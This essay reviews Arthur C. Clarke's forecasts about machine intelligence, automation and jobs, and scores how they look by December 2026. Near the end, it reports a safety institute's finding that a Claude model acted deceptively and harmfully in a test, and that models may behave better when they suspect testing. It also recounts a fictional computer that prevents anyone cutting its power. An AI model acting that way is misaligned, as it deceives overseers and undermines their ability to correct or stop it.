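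The next date Clarke gave was very close to this one. In August 1999 *Asiaweek* published his chronology of the coming century. Bishop (1999) quoted it at length in *Re*, a post to a mailing list. The chronology has artificial intelligence reaching the human level in 2020. From then on there are "two intelligent species on Planet Earth", one of which evolves far more rapidly than biology would permit. In the same year, probes carrying AIs leave for the nearer stars.

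Clarke repeated the forecast in November 2001, when he spoke by video link from Sri Lanka to an audience in Massachusetts. Kurzweil (2001) recorded the same date, 2020, in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*. Open Culture's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts in 2001 What the World Will Look* describes a version in *Reader's Digest*. It gives the date for human-level AI as "by 2030", but only because it groups the predictions by decade.

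It is hard to know how confident Clarke was in this chronology. He said he had left out many possible disasters because optimism "may help to create a self-fulfilling prophecy", so he was partly trying to encourage the future he described. The chronology also includes commercial cold fusion in 2002 and his own stay in an orbiting Hilton for his hundredth birthday in 2017.

The chronology has no separate date for machines that surpass people. It continues for another eighty years, with human explorers setting off for nearby stars in 2095. In his Caltech article, Clarke had thought it pointless to discuss what would follow ultraintelligent machines. He included the idea of rapid self-improvement in the chronology's entry for 2020 but ignored it in later entries. If machines had been evolving that quickly since 2020, it is strange that humans should still be leading expeditions seventy-five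 years later.

In the same year he added a postscript to "The Obsolescence of Man" for the Millennium Edition, discussing HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001* that converses fluently and plays chess. In the film, HAL became operational in 1992, and Clarke recalled that even 1992 had seemed reasonable when he and Kubrick wrote the script between 1964 and 1968. But he wrote that building a computer with anything like HAL's abilities had "proved far more difficult than any of the enthusiasts for artificial intelligence imagined", and that some of their predictions "now make embarrassing reading".

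Clarke did not mention that he had been one of the enthusiasts. By his Caltech forecast, an ultraintelligent machine, which would far surpass HAL, was due within the next two years. He had also been too cautious about one detail. He had thought the scene in which HAL reads the astronauts' lips somewhat improbable, but by 1999 researchers were working hard on lip-reading by computer.

| Year | Source | What Clarke expected | When |
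|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Chart of the future | Artificial intelligence | About 2000 |
| 1962 | Chart of the future | Machine intelligence exceeds ours | 2080 |
| 1964 | BBC broadcast | Computers begin to think | Within a generation |
| 1968 | "The Mind of the Machine" | Intelligent machines give way to ultraintelligent ones | Within a few computer generations, perhaps of months each |
| About 1970 | Caltech article | Ultraintelligent machines | Probably by 2001 |
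| 1977 | Address on the telephone | A device that matches the brain in a limited area | Well before 2076 |
| 1986 | *July 20, 2019* (several writers) | The beginnings of human-level ability | 2019 |
| 1999 | Chronology | Human-level artificial intelligence | 2020 |

### Full unemployment

In "The Mind of the Machine", Clarke called the fear that automation would destroy jobs "both well grounded and premature". He thought automation had so far created more work than it destroyed, and that this might continue for some decades. But he expected that long before the late twenty-first century, the abilities of average and even superior people would be as hard to sell as muscle power. Society would then have to organise itself around "full unemployment".

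He expected a few jobs to survive, such as handyman, gardener, construction worker and fisherman. These jobs need little data processing, but they do need dexterity and adaptability, because no two tasks are quite the same. He foresaw specially bred apes competing even for these. His Caltech article is less consistent about manual work. In it he wrote that manual labourers have no function left even in 1970, and that people with only clerical or executive skills will be next. In the 2001 version of his chronology, human work ends in 2040.

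Clarke's remedy was education. In 1968 he wanted to bring the whole human race to the level of the average college graduate, which he called the "minimum survival level", within fifty years. By the time of the Caltech article, he no longer thought this was enough. He wrote that society would soon have no place for anyone as ignorant as a mid-century graduate, and that the main social problem would be raising the school-leaving age to about 120.

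Clarke said much less about how people without wages would live. He imagined a generation that took for granted a basic income that works out to $100,000 a year in 1984 money, and he left others to work out the practical details. Whether full unemployment means leisure or poverty depends on those details. If a few people own the machines and everyone else has nothing to sell, even well-educated people will be unable to pay the rent.

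### Two societies

Clarke also revised his picture of how people and machines would live together. "The Obsolescence of Man" ends with humanity either dropped from its partnership with machines or kept as a museum specimen. In the 1968 essay, the ultraintelligent machines live apart from people, with their own culture, deep in the sea or in orbit. The two societies "interact continuously but lightly", with no areas of conflict. People can consult everything the machines know, though they will not understand much of it. Clarke now saw no reason why coexistence should not be stable, "at least for many centuries".

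The two accounts are partly compatible, since a physical merger might fail where two separate societies would not. But Clarke's only evidence for stability is a comparison with the Amish of Pennsylvania, who have rejected much of the technology around them and still prosper. American law protects the Amish, and their neighbours are people much like themselves who gain little by disturbing them. Clarke does not say what would similarly protect people from machines, or why machines that wanted more of the Earth would leave most of it to wilderness.

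Clarke did not expect the arrangement to last for ever. He thought the machines would eventually pursue goals that people could not comprehend, and might go off into the galaxy. He also offered another possibility, taken from a Fredric Brown short story in which people ask a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer replies, "Now there is," after making sure that nobody can cut off its power.

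## Which of Clarke's predictions about machine intelligence have come true?

Clarke predicted that machines would translate, beat every chess grandmaster and produce original mathematics, and by December 2026 they could do all three. His dates for human-level intelligence were all too early. It is too soon to judge his date of 2080 for machines that surpass people, or his forecast that paid work will end.

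Clarke rarely said what would count as success. "Artificial intelligence", the chart's entry for 2000, could mean anything from a draughts program, which already existed in the 1950s, to a machine that equals a person. The table applies a fairly demanding test to each claim. It lists 1962 as the date of the claims in "The Obsolescence of Man", although their wording comes from the Millennium Edition.

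| Claim | Made in | What would count as success | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating machines by 1970 | 1962 | People can rely on unedited machine translations of ordinary text | True, but over 40 years late |
| People will still play chess when every grandmaster is a machine | 1968 | Machines beat the world champion and people keep playing | True |
| Machines can exceed their designers' abilities | 1962 | A machine supplies the main idea for a result that had eluded experts | True |
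| Artificial intelligence by 2000 | 1962 | A machine does most intellectual work as well as a person | Wrong |
| Ultraintelligent machines, probably by 2001 | About 1970 | A machine surpasses everyone at all intellectual work | Wrong |
| Human-level AI in 2020 | 1999 | Same test as for 2000 | Wrong, but the nearest of the three |
| Machine intelligence exceeds ours by 2080 | 1962 | Same test as for 2001 | Open |
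| Human work ends in 2040 | 2001 | Hardly anyone can sell their labour | Open |
| Some manual jobs last longest | 1968 | Machines take over desk work first | Right so far |
| More intelligence brings more cooperativeness | 1962 | More capable machines cooperate more, other things being equal | Doubtful |

### Translation, chess and original work

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government, found machine translation slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive, and most research funding ended. The US Air Force began using the program Systran to translate Russian technical papers in 1970, so Clarke's prediction could count as correct by a lenient standard. But the output was rough, and machine translation only became good enough for everyday use around 2016, when Google rebuilt its service on neural networks.

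IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Programs now beat every grandmaster easily, and people still play, as Clarke expected. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but could only play chess, so a machine can surpass people at a demanding task without anything like general intelligence.

The claim about original work matters more to Clarke's argument that machines can outdo their makers. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables.

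Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but the hypothesis was that the number of steps must always grow exponentially with *n*. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, and reports that an internal Claude model found the core of it with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's version came with a proof that a computer had checked line by line.

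In November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". In the same month AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody could have told the machines how to obtain these results, because nobody knew how. Mathematics suits machines unusually well, though, because a program can check a proof but not the quality of a novel.

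### Some tasks or all tasks

All three of Clarke's dates for machines at or above the human level were too early. In 2000 and 2001 no program could reliably hold an ordinary conversation. In 2020 the best-known language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, wrote fluent paragraphs but got most five-digit additions wrong.

How close machines have come since then depends on which people they are compared with. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its newest public model.

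That model still falls short on nearly three in five projects. But the projects range from architecture to animation and data analysis, and the people who did them were specialists. Few people could do even two of these jobs to a professional standard, so an AI that fails most of the projects may already be more versatile than any one person, though still less capable than people collectively.

The chart's entry for 2080 is similarly ambiguous. If machines only have to surpass people at some tasks, the entry was already true in 1962, because computers were better than people at arithmetic before Clarke drew up the chart. No current system meets the stricter reading, in which a machine surpasses everyone at every task, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would.

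*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts for a milestone between these two, when AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047. The assumption makes the dates earlier because it excludes the possibility that the milestone comes later or never. The respondents answered in April and May, before the mathematical results of the autumn. These estimates suggest that Clarke's date of 2080 is more likely to be too late than too early.

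### Jobs

Full unemployment has not come close to happening. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month.

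AI's effect on jobs may show up in reduced hiring rather than layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) described a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report attributed the gap to workers companies never hired, and named AI as a possible cause. High interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic could also explain part of it.

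Figures in the same report fit Clarke's forecast about which jobs would last. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so for now AI is creating work in one of the four trades Clarke named in 1968.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a partial test of the dexterity that Clarke expected to protect such jobs. General-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That success rate is too low for a job such as gardening, and a real garden is less predictable than a simulation. But the models were not built to control robots, so the result also suggests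 that these jobs may not be safe for long.

Clarke's contrary claim of about 1970, that manual labourers already had no function left, was simply wrong.

### Are more intelligent machines more cooperative?

Arb's spreadsheet of Clarke's predictions includes Clarke's remark that he was "almost tempted to argue that only unintelligent machines can be malevolent". Arb marked it wrong and cited a collection of cases in which AI systems achieved their goals as literally specified but defeated the purpose behind them. These are weak counterexamples, since many of the systems were simple programs and Clarke's remark is about intelligent ones.

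The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, had acted harmfully and deceptively towards a real software project during a test, though no harm resulted. When the institute asked the model separately about such conduct, the model often said that the conduct would be harmful. This counts against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine will behave well because it can work out what is right.

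The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less, but this supports Clarke only if their greater intelligence was the cause. Anthropic trains its models to behave well, and that training may have improved along with their abilities. The newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so some may have behaved better because they suspected a test. To find out whether intelligence itself makes machines cooperative, researchers would have to compare models that differ in ability but were trained to behave in the same way and are equally unaware of being tested.

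One incident refutes the rule only if Clarke meant it to have no exceptions. However, the incident does show that intelligence does not guarantee that a machine is safe.

### Arb's count of Clarke's predictions

Clarke made hundreds of other predictions, and his success with those is some evidence of how good his judgement was. Arb searched its files of non-fiction with pattern-matching software and by hand, then had contractors mark each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The contractors also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (generally known at the time) to 5 (no trend pointed to it).

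Holden Karnofsky commissioned the work while he was co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy and published the results in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. These are Clarke's scores on predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| Predictions | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, ignoring ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 129 | 148 | 48 | 46.6% |
| Technology only | 85 | 82 | 29 | 50.9% |
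| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58.3% |
| Difficulty 4 or 5, technology only, with a definite date | 6 | 5 | 2 | 54.5% |

The last two rows suggest that Clarke did slightly better on hard questions than on easy ones, but with so few predictions this could easily be chance.

Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave each one the average horizon of its author's dated predictions, which for Clarke was 37 years. An undated claim in *Profiles of the Future*, which Arb dates to 1960, therefore came due in 1997. Arb did not apply this deadline strictly. It credited Clarke for writing that gravitational waves would be "fantastically difficult to detect", which it read charitably as a prediction that physicists would eventually detect them. They did so in 2015.

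The date of 1960 is doubtful. Clarke says that a naive extrapolation would have had people travelling at 100,000 miles an hour well before 1970, "which we didn't". He can't have written that in 1960, so Arb must have used a later edition. Some of the forecasts may have been made ten or twenty years closer to their target dates than the spreadsheet shows.

The authorship of *July 20, 2019* is also doubtful, so Clarke may not deserve the credit or blame for its predictions. The book supplied at least four of the correct predictions in the strictest class, including insulin pumps implanted under the skin and adaptive car suspension, as well as many of the failures. Karnofsky says that Arb never used fiction as a source, but the book contains invented scenes from the future, and Arb counted a joke about a pregnant husband in a personal advertisement as a failed prediction of male pregnancy.

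Arb marked three of the AI predictions from *Profiles* correct. These were that machines of enormous mental power could be quite small, that the first thinking machines might be grown rather than constructed, and that computers might start simple and build their own networks in pursuit of set goals. The last two describe machine learning fairly well, since engineers let a network adjust itself towards a goal rather than writing a system's abilities by hand. Arb rated all three as speculative but on trend, and called the last "vague, trivial". That seems harsh, since most AI researchers of the 1970s and early 1980s were trying to program intelligence in explicit rules.

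Besides the remark on malevolence, Arb marked as wrong Clarke's prediction that a machine could replace its owner on the telephone without anyone noticing. Clarke wrote that such impersonation might be part of social life "a century from now", or about 2060, but Arb gave it the standard deadline of 1997. Arb's note on the entry links to a report of a bank robbery that used a cloned voice. Voice cloning has improved a great deal since then, so the prediction now seems to have come true before 2060.

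### What the scores are worth

Karnofsky judged that Clarke "seems pretty solid overall", though less impressive than Asimov, because many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would not be very exciting. Arb's data support this. For example, Arb credits Clarke with predicting that nobody would travel at the speed of light by 2010.

Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics had replied that long-range forecasts are worthless. This led to his interest in Clarke, Asimov and Heinlein. He concluded that current forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's or Clarke's. Leech (2022), reporting on Arb's work in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, found that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

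The programmer Dan Luu took a much gloomier view, finding that every futurist he checked from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones had a poor record. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent. Kurzweil's admirers had claimed 86 per cent for the same list of predictions, so a score can depend more on how strictly the predictions are marked than on the predictions themselves. Karnofsky cited two other assessments of Kurzweil. In one, his predictions for 2009 were right about as often as wrong, and in the other, his predictions for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right.

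Luu and Karnofsky disagree less than their percentages suggest, because they scored different people by different standards. Neither has a baseline for how often a well-informed ordinary person would have been right. Karnofsky admits this and asks readers to look at the predictions. Arb also offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got it to correct.

Luu's explanation of why some forecasters succeed is more useful than his scores. He found that accurate forecasters knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes, while poor ones applied a few big ideas to everything. Clarke fits both descriptions. He knew communications satellite technology well, and his forecasts about it were excellent. On AI he relied on what researchers such as Good and Minsky told him, and he shared their excessive optimism about dates. His average of 51 per cent over rockets, medicine and television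 is therefore a poor guide to the odds that his forecast for 2080 will come true.

### Reviewers of the book

Early reviewers paid little attention to Clarke's machines. Kirkus Reviews (1962) complained that the book eventually read like "so much avant garde advertising copy" and that "man, as we've known him, vanishes completely" in it. The second point was Clarke's own thesis in one chapter.

A year later Michael Crichton, then a Harvard student and later the author of *Jurassic Park*, reviewed the book warmly for the *Harvard Crimson* in *The Shape of the Future*. He thought the pages on space flight were "the least whimsical and most interesting part of the book" and agreed with Clarke that something quieter and safer would replace the rocket. Sixty years later, every spacecraft still leaves the Earth on a rocket. Crichton did not discuss machine intelligence, which has since advanced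 far enough to prove theorems.

Crichton doubted one forecast, that satellites would make live television from abroad important. He asked who in New York would stay up until three in the morning to watch the Tokyo Olympics. A satellite relayed the 1964 Games, and live sport later became a staple of international television.

Clarke revised the book over the years, so later readers were not all judging the same text. Dreaming About Other Worlds' *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C. Clarke* (2010) noted that in the edition revised up to 1984, facts had replaced much of the original speculation, and Clarke had added new speculation to reflect advances in computing. The translating machines in the Millennium Edition's chart were still not good enough for everyday use when Tim Radford reviewed that edition in the Guardian in 2011, but they were within about five years. In July 2016 Andrej Karpathy,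 an AI researcher then at OpenAI, reviewed the book on Goodreads and called it "a fascinating exploration" of prediction.
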